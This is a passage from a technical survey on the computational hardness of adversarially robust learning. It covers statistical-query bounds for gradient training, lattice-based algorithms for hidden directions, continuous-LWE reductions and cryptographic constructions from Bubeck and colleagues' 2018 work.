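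Training p weights for T steps therefore takes T × p queries. Training a network with a million weights for a million steps takes 10¹² queries. In the earlier example with one hidden direction, 100,000 dimensions and nine matched moments, the lower bound was about 10⁹⁹ queries at a tolerance of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Momentum, adaptive step sizes and a different architecture don't help, because the query model allows any query function and any computation between queries.

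The first premise holds for most training methods. Batch normalisation is a partial exception because it rescales a network's internal values using statistics of the whole batch, which makes each example's loss depend on the others. But those statistics are averages, so a learner could query them first.

The second premise is less secure. The lower bound depends on an oracle that may choose its errors to hinder the learner. In a real training run, the learner receives averages over actual examples. The small errors in these averages are not chosen to hinder it, and they carry information about individual examples.

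### Adversarial training uses the same kind of query

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with the worst loss that a perturbation of length at most r can cause:

max over ‖z‖ ≤ r of L(w, x + z, y).

Searching for the worst perturbation gives the learner no extra access to the data. For a fixed network, the worst-case loss at an example depends only on that example. So does its derivative with respect to a weight, which is the derivative of L at the worst perturbation. The average of this derivative is therefore another statistical query.

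In practice, programs only approximate the worst perturbation. They take a few gradient steps on the input to raise the loss, and shorten the perturbation to length r if it gets longer. These steps depend only on the network and the single example, so the conclusion is the same. If the search starts at a random point, the query function can average over the starting points.

### Training on the full construction

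One example is logistic regression on the version of the task with the label coordinate, which is 0 for class 0 and ρ for class 1. It computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant and turns the result into a probability of class 1. The gradient for each weight is the average of (predicted probability − label) × coordinate.

If all weights start at 0, every predicted probability is 1/2. The gradient for the label coordinate is −ρ/4, or −0.0025 when ρ = 0.01. The gradient for every other coordinate is exactly 0, because both classes have mean 0. At every step, the weight of the label coordinate grows and the other weights stay at 0. With exact averages and a step size of 1, the classifier is right on every input after two steps, but it is the fragile threshold on the label coordinate.

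Adversarial training of the same model at a radius r above ρ/2 instead drives all the weights to 0 and produces a classifier no better than a coin toss. The worst perturbation lowers the score of the correct class by r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Averaged over the two classes, this score is w₀ρ/2 before the attack and w₀ρ/2 − r‖w‖ after it, where w₀ is the weight of the label coordinate. The average after the attack is negative unless all the weights are 0. Because the logistic loss is convex, its average is at least the loss at the average score, which exceeds ln 2 when that score is negative. With all the weights at 0, the model can give every input probability 1/2, and its loss is then exactly ln 2, the minimum.

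A neural network could in principle represent the vote over the hidden directions. But if its gradients carry no more information than answers to statistical queries, then for all but a tiny fraction of hidden subspaces, an oracle can answer as if both classes were exactly Gaussian apart from the label coordinate. On such data, a perturbation of length ρ/2 makes the two classes identical, so no robust classifier exists. Adversarial training could teach the network to ignore the label coordinate, but the network would not learn another way to separate the classes. Its average worst-case loss on new inputs would stay at about 0.69 or above.

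The training loss could still fall. In 10,000 dimensions, two random inputs are typically about 141 apart, so balls of radius 1.5 around the training points do not overlap. A large enough network could memorise a label for each ball without learning anything about new inputs. The statistical-query model also no longer describes training once the network memorises, because averages over the training set then stop approximating averages over the distribution.

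### Batch size and precision

The reliability of the second premise depends on the batch size and the numerical precision of the gradients. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) works out the relation. (PAC, for "probably approximately correct", is the standard model of learning from individual examples.) In the paper's model of SGD, inputs are strings of n bits, and each step uses a fresh batch of b examples. Each step clips every derivative to between −1 and 1, averages it over the batch, and rounds the average to a multiple of a fixed number q. An average near the midpoint between two multiples may be rounded either way.

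If the batch size b is large compared with log(n)/q², where q is the rounding step, SGD is no stronger than learning from statistical queries. Sampling errors are then much smaller than q, so the learner could get the same information from an oracle with tolerance q/8 as it gets from the rounded gradients. This assumes that the numbers of weights and steps are polynomial in n.

If b is below 1/(8q), SGD can simulate any learner that uses individual examples. The average of a yes-or-no query over b examples is a multiple of 1/b, so a learner that knows the average to within less than 1/(2b) can work out the exact count. It can then isolate one example, as follows:

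1. Count how many examples in the batch begin with a given string of bits, and for each later position, how many of those have a 1 there.
2. If several examples match, extend the string by a 0 or a 1, chosen at random in proportion to the counts, and repeat with a fresh batch.
3. If exactly one example matches, each count is 0 or 1, and together they spell out the rest of that example.

With 4,096 examples of random bits, each additional bit halves the number of matches, so about 12 bits are enough to isolate one example. The procedure returns a fair sample from the distribution, and repeating it provides as many samples as the simulated learner needs.

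A gradient step can carry out such a count. In one construction, the model is f(x) = 1 − w·Φ(x), where Φ is the list of query functions, the weights w start at 0, and the loss is half the squared error. The model initially outputs 1 for every input, so only examples with label 0 contribute to the gradient. The gradient is therefore minus the average of Φ over the batch, with Φ counted as 0 for examples with label 1. After one step of size 1, the weights contain the answers to the queries. Other parts of the network use those answers to set up the next query.

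For n = 10,000 and a batch of 4,096, leaving out an unspecified constant in the third column, the thresholds are:

| Rounding step q | Can simulate any learner if b is below | No stronger than statistical queries if b is well above | Batch of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 128 | 10 million | Undecided |
| 2⁻²⁴ | 2.1 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | Can simulate any learner |

These two rounding steps are roughly the relative precision of 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers, though the comparison is loose because floating-point numbers are spaced more closely near zero. The theorem does not guarantee that the statistical-query bound applies at either step. For a batch of 4,096, the guarantee requires a rounding step above about 0.05, which leaves only about four bits of each derivative. Abbe and colleagues do not know what SGD can do between the two thresholds.

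The bound is even harder to apply to gradient descent that uses the same m training examples at every step. If m is below 1/(8q), this method can simulate any learner that needs m samples. At q = 2⁻²⁴, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are within that limit. The guarantee that the method is no stronger than statistical queries requires m to exceed a constant times T × p × log(1/q)/q². For a million weights (p), 10,000 steps (T) and q = 2⁻¹⁰, that is about 7 × 10¹⁶ examples. Most practitioners draw random batches from a fixed training set, a case for which Abbe and colleagues expect similar results but do not work them out.

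Abbe and colleagues prove their positive result with a highly artificial network. Its starting weights encode the entire algorithm it simulates, and its units use a special activation function with five linear pieces. The result therefore does not mean that ordinary networks can learn the hidden subspace, and Abbe and colleagues do not think that modern deep learning works like their constructions.

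The simulation also cannot make a slow algorithm fast. If the model can be any differentiable function, no matter how long it takes to evaluate, and the inputs have finitely many digits, SGD with a small enough q can simulate the exhaustive search over all candidate subspaces in polynomially many steps. The exponential bound on queries therefore does not carry over to the number of gradient steps, but computing the model's output would require the exponential work of the search. A network of feasible size gains from the simulation only if there is a fast algorithm that works on individual samples.

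### Where the query model predicts wrongly

The query model can also give wrong predictions about standard SGD on simple problems. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, collect several cases and attribute the errors to the model letting the oracle's noise be adversarial.

In their own example, inputs are lists of d values, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label equals one unknown coordinate. A learner can find that coordinate by discarding every coordinate that disagrees with the label on any sample. With d = 10,000, the chance that any wrong coordinate survives 30 samples is about 1 in 100,000. SGD on a simple, sparsely connected two-layer network also needs only on the order of log d steps.

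Suppose the learner queries a whole vector, and the oracle may return any vector within Euclidean distance τ of the true average. The natural query is label × input/√d. Its average is 0.01 in the right position and 0 everywhere else, so an oracle with a tolerance of 0.01 can erase the signal. Real sampling noise is spread over all d = 10,000 positions, so the signal is still detectable. Barzilai and Shamir prove that a learner with this oracle needs at least τ²d/2 queries. At 1/τ² samples per query, the predicted requirement is d/2, or 5,000 samples, instead of about 30.

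The oracle in the 2018 theorem differs in allowing a separate error for each average. With that oracle, 10,000 queries at a tolerance of 0.2, one for each position, would find the coordinate. Among class 1 inputs, the share with a +1 is 1 at the right position and 1/2 at any other, so errors of up to 0.2 cannot hide the difference. The example therefore shows how much the form of the noise matters, but it does not contradict the 2018 bound.

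Two further cases come from earlier work:

- To estimate the average of random d × d matrices of bounded size, the query model predicts a number of samples polynomial in d, but order log d samples are enough.
- To find a direction hidden in noisy d × d matrices, the query model predicts order d² samples, but gradient methods need only order d.

In all of these cases, the query model overestimates a complexity that is at most polynomial. None of them shows ordinary SGD solving a problem for which the query model predicts exponential complexity. The only such example Barzilai and Shamir discuss is parity, the odd-or-even task from the previous section, which SGD can learn on an artificial network that simulates Gaussian elimination. Experiments strongly suggest that SGD fails to learn parities on standard networks, as the query model predicts.

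### A lower bound for ordinary SGD

Barzilai and Shamir also prove a lower bound that does not use the query model. The inputs are standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and the target is sin(u·x) for an unknown vector u of length √d. The learner is a two-layer network whose output is the sum of its hidden units. SGD uses one fresh example per step, a step size of at most 1/d, and the correlation loss, which is minus the product of the output and the target.

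With high probability, the loss stays exponentially close to its starting value for about exp(d^(1/3)) steps. This holds even if each hidden unit computes a sine, in which case a single unit could represent the target exactly. The bound is about 2 million steps for d = 3,072 and 2 billion for d = 10,000, although the theorem applies only above an unspecified dimension.

The target is hard to learn because it oscillates fast. In 10,000 dimensions, u·x has standard deviation 100, so the sine goes through about 16 full periods within one standard deviation. Unless a hidden unit's weights already point almost along u, the sine's positive and negative parts cancel in the average gradient, leaving it with length at most about √d · e^(−d/2). The gradient from a single example is far larger.

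Each update to a hidden unit adds a multiple of the current input to its weights. If those multiples were fixed numbers, the weights would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and their overlap with u would stay near 1/√d. In training, however, the multiples depend on the current input and all the earlier ones. Most of the proof shows that the weights still behave much like a random walk, as long as rare, very large gradients do not dominate.

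This is the kind of result that the 2018 construction lacks, but the two settings differ in several ways:

| | Sine target | Hidden-subspace task |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Exactly Gaussian | Non-Gaussian along the hidden directions |
| Target | A number between −1 and 1 | One of two classes |
| Hidden directions | One | k |
| Source of difficulty | Fast oscillation | Matched moments |
| Training covered | Ordinary SGD with the correlation loss | Any method that uses only statistical queries |
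| Robust classifier | None at a constant radius | Exists at a large constant radius |

The last difference matters most. Along u, the sine changes sign every π/√d, which is about 0.03 in 10,000 dimensions. Every input is therefore within 0.016 of a sign change, so a classifier that predicts the sign correctly cannot be robust at any useful radius. The theorem shows that ordinary SGD can fail to find a hidden direction, but it does not apply to tasks that have a robust solution.

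Barzilai and Shamir's general theorem covers non-Gaussian inputs if they have light tails and stable lengths, the gradients are well behaved, and the average gradient is provably small whenever the network's first layer is poorly aligned with the hidden directions. They prove this last condition only for Gaussian inputs. Extending the result to the full 2018 construction would also require handling the label coordinate, which gives ordinary training a clear signal, and the perturbed inputs of adversarial training.

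Another of their results is closer to moment matching. Suppose the target depends on a single direction, the length of u does not grow with d, and the first Hermite polynomial that correlates with the target has degree k ≥ 2. Ordinary SGD with the correlation loss then needs about d^(k−1) steps, which is about a billion for k = 4 and d = 1,000. Small changes to the algorithm, such as using each batch more than once, can reduce this number, so the limit applies to this form of SGD and not to gradient methods in general.

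### Experiments with a hidden direction

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains networks on the 2018 construction itself. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) came closest in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, where they trained two-layer networks to tell a standard Gaussian from a distribution that is Gaussian except along one direction. Along that direction, each sample from the second class is about −0.95 or +0.95 with equal probability, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.30. This is a thicker version of class A from the worked case, and it also matches the Gaussian's first three moments.

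The networks had 5d hidden units and learned the task from about d² samples per class, but not from a number proportional to d. According to Székely and colleagues, a wide class of polynomial-time algorithms also needs d² samples. Networks whose first layer stayed at its random starting values did no better than guessing, even with d² samples. When the first layer was trained, some of its units came to point along the hidden direction.

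Theoretical results for simpler learners also give polynomial sample counts. *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) proves that SGD on a single unit with fixed-length weights finds a direction hidden in the fourth moment from slightly more than d³ samples. Simulations in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) showed the same d³ growth for a similar form of SGD in a denoising task. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025), FastICA, a standard algorithm for finding non-Gaussian directions, needs at least order d⁴ samples, while SGD on a suitably smoothed loss needs only d². In 1,000 dimensions, these powers of d range from a million to a trillion.

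Gradient training can thus find a hidden direction when the signal appears at the fourth moment. This is consistent with the statistical-query bound, which becomes exponential only when the number of matched moments grows with d. These studies use ordinary training, so they also do not show how adversarial training behaves on such data.

### Fragile networks on easy tasks

Gradient training can also produce a fragile network even when a robust one is easy to find. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Feature Averaging* for data in k clusters. The cluster centres are perpendicular and have length √d, and each input is a centre plus standard Gaussian noise. About half of the clusters belong to each class, and training uses the class labels but not the cluster labels.

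A robust network for this task can use one hidden unit per cluster. To change its answer, an attacker must move an input about halfway to a cluster of the other class, a distance of √(d/2). Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent from small starting weights instead aligns each hidden unit with an average of the centres in one class. Such a network classifies nearly all inputs correctly, but a small push away from all the centres of the correct class and towards all those of the other class changes its answer.

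We can estimate the length of that push. If the weight vector is the sum of one class's centres minus the sum of the other's, its length is √(kd), and a typical input has a score of about d in favour of the correct class. The distance to the decision boundary is therefore about d/√(kd) = √(d/k). With d = 3,072 and k = 10, the network withstands perturbations of length about 18, compared with 39 for the robust network. With 100 clusters, the network's limit drops to about 5.5, while the robust network's stays at 39.

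A program can recover the clusters here just by comparing distances, so computation is not the obstacle. In this example, two inputs are about √(2d) ≈ 78 apart if they come from the same cluster and about 2√d ≈ 111 apart if they come from different clusters. Li and colleagues also prove that the same kind of network becomes optimally robust, without adversarial training, if it is trained on cluster labels instead of class labels. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, more detailed labels also improved robustness.

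Training may also approach the most robust solution slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two hidden units trained on two points, one from each class, at −1 and +1 on a line. The most robust classifier has its decision boundary at 0. Gradient descent converges to this classifier, but for almost all starting weights the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only like 1/log t after t steps, so halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. The loss of robustness can still be small. If the distance is 0.5/ln t, which is typical for moderate starting weights, the boundary is 0.07 from 0 after a thousand steps and 0.04 after a million.

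A fragile network is therefore weak evidence that robust learning is computationally hard. Ordinary training gives high accuracy but poor robustness on both the 2018 construction and the clusters. Changing the labels is enough to correct this on the clusters, but no change of loss, architecture or training schedule can help on the 2018 construction if the learner accesses the data only through statistical queries.

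## Whether other algorithms can escape the bound

The statistical-query bound does not cover algorithms that examine individual inputs. In 2018 Bubeck and colleagues still believed that no efficient algorithm of any kind could solve their task, and wrote that a polynomial-time way around the bound "would be a remarkable breakthrough in SQ theory".

### Parities and Gaussian elimination

The exceptions known in 2018 all resembled the parity task, in which the label is 1 if an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Write s_i = 1 if bit i belongs to the subset and s_i = 0 otherwise. Each labelled input is then a linear equation in the s_i, with arithmetic modulo 2 (so that 1 + 1 = 0). With three bits, suppose the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have labels 1, 1 and 0:

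s₁ + s₂ = 1
s₂ + s₃ = 1
s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. Gaussian elimination does this systematically in about n³ operations for n bits. Averages help little because every wrong subset predicts the labels correctly exactly half the time, even one that differs from the right subset by a single bit.

Elimination works only if the labels are almost free of errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, 100 equations are all correct only about once in 38,000 attempts. Elimination also adds equations, and a sum of 50 such equations is correct with probability only 0.500007.

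### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so it also works with individual inputs. Bubeck and colleagues could not prove that it fails on their task, but they argued informally that it does. Both classes match many moments of the same Gaussian, so the distances from an input to the two classes have very similar distributions.

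In the worked case with thickness 0.1, planted along 100 of 10,000 directions, the squared distance between two inputs of class A averages 20,000, with a standard deviation of 282.1. Between an input of class A and one of class B, the average is the same and the standard deviation is 282.5. The closest training example is therefore almost equally likely to come from either class. This case matches only three moments, and matching more makes the distance distributions more alike.

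A training example very close to the input would be informative, because its hidden coordinates would have to resemble the input's. But the chance that a random training example lies within half the usual distance of the input is below 10^(−1,000). Bubeck and colleagues conclude that nearest-neighbour classification probably needs exponentially many samples.

### Finding a hidden direction from integer relations

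A second kind of exception, which appeared in 2021, concerns hidden directions themselves. Diakonikolas and Kane found an efficient algorithm for cases where the one-dimensional distribution consists of isolated points or extremely thin peaks. In *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2022), Zadik, Song and colleagues independently found a similar algorithm for evenly spaced points.

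Consider the coin-toss distribution at thickness zero, where every input has a hidden coordinate of exactly −1 or +1. In two dimensions, suppose we observe three inputs:

z₁ = (0.2, 1.1), z₂ = (−1.4, −0.2), z₃ = (2.2, −0.4).

Three vectors in a plane always satisfy a linear relation, and here it is 2z₁ + 5z₂ + 3z₃ = 0. Taking the inner product with the unknown direction v gives

2t₁ + 5t₂ + 3t₃ = 0,

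where t_i = v·z_i is the hidden coordinate of z_i. Although v is unknown, each t_i must be −1 or +1. The only solution is (1, −1, 1), or the same with all signs reversed. Solving v·z₁ = 1 and v·z₂ = −1 then gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

In d dimensions, d + 1 inputs satisfy a relation λ₁z₁ + … + λ_{d+1}z_{d+1} = 0, whose coefficients any linear-algebra program can compute. The hidden coordinates again satisfy λ₁t₁ + … + λ_{d+1}t_{d+1} = 0. Trying all 2^(d+1) sign patterns would take too long, so the algorithm turns the search into a problem about lattices. A lattice is the set of all combinations of some given vectors with whole-number coefficients. For whole numbers n₁, …, n_{d+1}, the relevant lattice contains the vector

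(n₁, …, n_{d+1}, M · (λ₁n₁ + … + λ_{d+1}n_{d+1})),

where M is an enormous constant. This vector is short only if all the n_i are small and the weighted sum is almost exactly 0. The right signs give a vector of length √(d + 1), and with high probability every other vector, apart from its multiples, is far longer.

The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982, finds short lattice vectors in polynomial time. The vector it finds may be up to about 2^(d/2) times as long as the shortest, so M must be large enough to make every wrong vector longer than that. The version by Zadik and colleagues keeps about d⁴(log d)² binary digits of each coefficient. This is polynomial in d but hardly practical, since d = 100 requires about two billion digits. But the algorithm needs only d + 1 samples, while the best earlier efficient methods for the coin-toss case needed about d². Zadik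 and colleagues also prove that d − 1 samples are not enough to recover the direction exactly.

Their algorithm requires the points to be multiples of a common spacing. That holds for the two and three Hermite roots of the worked case, but not for the four roots ±0.742 and ±2.334, whose ratio is irrational. Diakonikolas and Kane allow any known finite set of points, which covers every Hermite distribution at thickness zero. This result did not contradict the statistical-query bounds known in 2021, which required layers of some thickness. The later proof without the chi-squared condition covers isolated points, so a task similar to the 2018 one now has both a statistical-query lower bound and an efficient algorithm.

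### How thin the layers must be

The algorithm depends on the points being almost exact. If the coin-toss distribution has thickness 0.1, the right signs give a weighted sum that is typically about a tenth as large as the sum for a random sign pattern, instead of 0. About 8% of all sign patterns come at least that close to 0, which in 100 dimensions means about 2 × 10²⁹ wrong patterns.

More samples provide more relations, which can in principle rule out the wrong patterns. But LLL may return a vector exponentially longer than the shortest, so it can still miss the right one. With d + 1 samples, there are about 2^Θ(d²) integer vectors that LLL might return. By chance, some of them bring the single weighted sum to within 2^(−Ω(d²)) of 0, so the noise must be even smaller for LLL to find the right vector.

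Diakonikolas and Kane use 2d samples instead, which satisfy d independent relations. A wrong vector is much less likely to nearly satisfy all of them, so the algorithm tolerates noise of about 2^(−Ω(d)). If the distribution has m points, their theorem requires noise below about 2^(−C·d·m²) for some constant C. With 100 dimensions, ten points and C = 1, that limit is about 10^(−3,000).

The thickness in the 2018 task is 1/m for m points, or 0.1 for ten. It shrinks only as a small power of d, so the lattice algorithm does not solve the task. Both theorems also cover only a single hidden direction. Zadik and colleagues compare LLL with Gaussian elimination because both rely on exact algebraic structure that a little noise destroys.

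### Bounds for polynomial tests

Researchers have also proved lower bounds for algorithms that can use individual samples more flexibly than statistical queries allow. A low-degree test computes a polynomial in all the numbers in the data set and compares the result with a threshold. It can multiply coordinates from different samples, which a single statistical query cannot do. Many eigenvector methods correspond to polynomials of degree about log d.

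The usual lower bounds cover only polynomials whose averages on Gaussian data and on the data in question differ by a large multiple of their standard deviation. A polynomial could fail this condition and still lie on opposite sides of a threshold for the two kinds of data. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, proved the first substantial bound without the condition. (PTF stands for polynomial threshold function.)

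One theorem concerns telling a standard Gaussian in d dimensions from a distribution with one random hidden direction that matches m moments, where m is even. For any constant c between 0 and 1/4, if a test uses fewer than d^((1/4−c)m) samples and a polynomial whose degree is below a small power of d, its probability of accepting differs by at most 0.11 between the two cases. A general polynomial of that degree has more than polynomially many coefficients, so evaluating it directly is infeasible for large d.

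The earlier bounds for low-degree tests have 1/2 in the exponent in place of 1/4. With m = 20 and c close to 0, this means about d¹⁰ samples for low-degree tests and d⁵ for general threshold tests. Some threshold tests do need fewer samples than the low-degree bound, since Diakonikolas and colleagues construct one that succeeds with about d^(m/4) samples on one particular family of distributions. In 1,000 dimensions, d⁵ is still 10¹⁵ samples, though the theorem also requires m to stay below a small power of d and may not apply when m = 20 and d = 1,000.

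The theorem places no condition on thickness, so it covers a single class of the 2018 task if there is only one hidden direction. It does not cover several hidden directions, or labelled data from two classes that share a direction. It does apply to isolated points, where the LLL algorithm succeeds with 2d samples, so a task can be hard for polynomial tests and still have an efficient algorithm.

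Bounds for the sum-of-squares hierarchy have the same limitation. The hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly powerful convex optimisation problems that gives the best known algorithms for many statistical tasks. For the coin-toss distribution, Zadik and colleagues report that the hierarchy fails with far fewer than d^(3/2) samples and low-degree methods fail with far fewer than d², while LLL succeeds with only d + 1.

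Samuel Hopkins's low-degree conjecture allows for such exceptions by requiring noise. It predicts that if low-degree tests fail on a highly symmetric problem, no efficient algorithm solves a noisy version of that problem. For hidden directions, the noisy version replaces each input z by √(1 − δ²)·z + δ·g, where g is fresh Gaussian noise. The same operation, with δ = 0.1, gave the worked case its thickness. However, the conjecture takes δ to be a constant, while the thickness of 1/m in the 2018 task shrinks as d grows. A constant thickness would eventually exceed the gap between the classes, which is of order 1/√m. The conjecture therefore supports the belief that the 2018 task is hard, but does not imply that it is.

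### Hardness from lattice problems

A reduction can give evidence that no efficient algorithm exists for a task, by showing that such an algorithm would also solve a problem researchers have long failed to solve. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) gives such a reduction for a close relative of the hidden-direction distributions.

Learning with errors (LWE) resembles learning parities from noisy labels, but uses arithmetic modulo a number q larger than 2. The learner receives random vectors a, each with an approximate value of a·s modulo q, and has to find the secret vector s. Many encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers rely on this problem being hard.

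In the continuous version, the secret is a direction v and the inputs x are standard Gaussian. Evenly spaced layers perpendicular to v divide the space. With each input, the learner receives a number z between 0 and 1, which gives, with a little noise, the distance from x to the layer before it as a fraction of the spacing. Keeping only the inputs with z near 0 leaves a stack of thin, evenly spaced slabs. Bruna and colleagues call this the homogeneous version.

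The same data can supply a classification task. Inputs with z near 0 form class 0 and inputs with z near 1/2 form class 1, so the slabs of one class lie halfway between the slabs of the other. If z were a random number unrelated to x, both classes would be exactly Gaussian and no classifier could beat chance. An efficient learner could therefore distinguish genuine values of z from random ones. Bruna and colleagues prove that doing so is as hard as certain lattice problems, such as estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any given lattice to within a polynomial factor.

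Their reduction uses the dual of a lattice L, the set of vectors whose inner product with every vector in L is a whole number. Suppose someone gives us a point u + w, where u is an unknown dual vector and w is a short unknown offset. The reduction finds w as follows:

1. Draw random vectors y from L and compute y·(u + w).
2. Discard the whole-number part. Because y·u is a whole number, what remains is the fractional part of y·w.
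3. Add a little Gaussian noise to y and to this fraction. The pairs are now samples of continuous LWE with hidden direction w/‖w‖.
4. Use the assumed algorithm for continuous LWE to find w, and subtract it to get u.

A quantum procedure then uses this ability to produce shorter random vectors from L. Repeating this eventually gives vectors short enough to solve the original lattice problem. Each round loses a factor of order √d, so the proof works only if the layers are at most about 1.25/√d apart, or 0.0125 in 10,000 dimensions. The layers can have any thickness smaller than their spacing, as long as it shrinks no faster than a power of 1/d.

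Bruna and colleagues also give a simple algorithm for wider spacing, which looks for a direction whose variance differs slightly from the Gaussian variance. For evenly spaced layers with a spacing of 0.84 and thickness zero, the difference is about 8 parts in 100 billion, so detecting it takes at least about 10²⁰ samples. The running time is exponential in the inverse square of the spacing, so it is less than exponential in d when the layers are much more than 1/√d apart.

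In the 2018 task, the layers are much further apart. Near the centre, neighbouring roots of He_m are about π/√m apart, and m is only a small power of d. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, extended the hardness result to such distances by reducing ordinary LWE directly to the continuous version. In their reduction, shorter LWE secrets give wider spacing between layers, so they keep the secrets short by using ones with few nonzero entries.

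If ordinary LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm, the spacing can be of order d^(−δ) for any constant δ > 0. If even nearly exponential-time algorithms cannot solve LWE, the spacing can be almost as large as 1/√(log d). Gupte and colleagues also derive hardness from lattice problems without a quantum step, so their result only requires those problems to be hard for classical computers.

These reductions rely on lattice problems being hard on general lattices, so an algorithm that works only on lattices with special structure would not refute that assumption.

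### How close the evidence comes to the 2018 task

Bruna and colleagues extend their result to several hidden directions by replacing them with Gaussian ones, one at a time. An efficient test that could distinguish k hidden directions from none would also have to detect one of these replacements, which amounts to solving the problem for one direction in a slightly smaller space.

When k is close to d, the layers can be a constant distance apart in the full space. With the wider spacing of Gupte and colleagues, the same argument would allow a separation of order d^(1/2−δ), close to the typical input length of √d. Therefore, if LWE is hard, evenly spaced layers can give a task that has a large robustness radius and is hard for every efficient algorithm.

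None of these results covers the exact distribution that Bubeck and colleagues used:

| | Position of the layers | Thickness | Hidden directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 task | Hermite roots, about π/√m apart near the centre | 1/m | k |
| Algorithm of Diakonikolas and Kane | Any known finite set | Exponentially small | One |
| Threshold-test bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues | Any that match m moments | Any, including zero | One |
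| Reduction of Bruna and colleagues | Even, at most about 1.25/√d apart | Small, but at least a power of 1/d | One or more |
| Reduction of Gupte and colleagues | Even, about d^(−δ) apart | Small, but at least a power of 1/d | One |

The spacing and thickness of the 2018 task fall within the range that Gupte and colleagues cover, but its layers lie at Hermite roots instead of being evenly spaced. Bruna and colleagues regard their result as answering whether the task is computationally hard, though strictly it answers this for a very similar task. Hermite roots are almost evenly spaced near the centre, and none of the algorithms above benefits from the difference at a thickness of 1/m. The 2018 belief therefore still looks plausible.

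### Random and pseudorandom bits

In their November 2018 note on pseudorandom generators, Bubeck and colleagues replaced the hidden subspace with a task based directly on cryptography. A pseudorandom generator is a function that expands a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random bits.

In the simplest version, class 0 consists of random strings of d bits, and class 1 consists of the outputs of a generator with seeds of d/2 bits. No efficient classifier can do noticeably better than chance, but a very robust classifier exists because the outputs make up only a tiny fraction of all strings.

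For d = 10,000, there are at most 2^5,000 outputs, and about 2^4,690 strings differ from any given output in at most 1,000 places. The probability that a random string is that close to some output is therefore at most about 2^(−310). A classifier that returns class 1 for strings within 500 flips of an output, and class 0 otherwise, withstands any 500 flipped bits. A similar rule for arbitrary real-valued changes has a radius of about 16 when every input has norm at most 100. In general, the radius is of order √d, which is the largest possible up to a constant factor. The rule is too slow to use because it requires searching all the outputs.

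To make the robust classifier efficient, Bubeck and colleagues chose a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs easy to recognise. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator works with remainders modulo N = p·q, where p and q are secret primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. For such N, every square modulo N that shares no factor with N has exactly one square root that is also a square. The generator starts from a number derived from the seed and repeatedly takes this root, each time outputting 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even.

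For example, let N = 7 × 11 = 77 and start from 4. The successive roots are 9, 25, 16 and 4, because 9² = 81 leaves remainder 4 and 25² = 625 leaves remainder 9, with the later roots found the same way. The output begins 1, 1, 0, 0. Anyone who knows the factors 7 and 11 can compute the roots easily. Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which states that recognising squares modulo N is hard, someone without the factors of a large N cannot tell the output from random bits, even when the seed is visible.

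In the final task, class 0 consists of random bits and class 1 of a seed followed by the generator's output. A classifier that knows p and q can recompute the output from the seed and check whether it matches. The label coordinate again makes ordinary learning easy. Compared with the hidden-subspace task, this one has a much larger robustness radius, and its hardness result applies to all efficient algorithms but depends on an unproved assumption. The assumption covers only classical computers, because Shor's quantum algorithm can factor N.

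### A gap and its repair

Akshay Degwekar and Vinod Vaikuntanathan noticed that an attacker can make the efficient classifier's check fail by flipping one bit of the seed, which changes the whole sequence that the classifier computes. Degwekar and colleagues explain that the classifier can undo a few flips by trying every possibility. For a string of 2,000 bits, that takes 2,000 attempts for one flip, about 3 × 10¹⁴ for five and about 4 × 10⁴⁷ for twenty. The classifier is therefore efficient only against a constant number of flips, far fewer than the constant fraction of all bits that Bubeck and colleagues had claimed.

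A slow robust classifier still exists, and learning is still hard, but the original argument does not establish that an efficient classifier can withstand large perturbations. Degwekar and colleagues do not rule out a cleverer use of p and q. They link the question to the long-standing open problem of whether the factors of N still help to distinguish the output from random bits when the number from which the roots start is missing entirely.

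Encoding every input with an error-correcting code repairs the construction. The classifier can then correct changes to a constant fraction of the encoded bits and apply the trapdoor to the exact original string. The code is public, so it does not help a learner who lacks the factors. In the published 2019 version, Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged the gap and adopted this fix.

The task that Degwekar and colleagues built from a function with a secret key also requires a weaker assumption, only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

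Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a task has a robust classifier, but a single efficient attacker defeats every classifier that an efficient learner can find. If the data are also easy to generate, one-way functions must exist. In the 2018 task, overwriting the label coordinate is such an attack if the task is hard for all efficient algorithms, as Bubeck and colleagues believe. An unconditional proof of that hardness would therefore prove that one-way functions exist, and hence that P ≠ NP.

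## How contrived the distribution is

Nobody expects the 2018 distribution to arise in practice. It combines four unusual features: the matched moments, the Gaussian background, the gap between the classes, and the label coordinate. How much this artificiality matters depends on which features are necessary for hardness, and we can find out by removing them one at a time.

### Matching fewer moments

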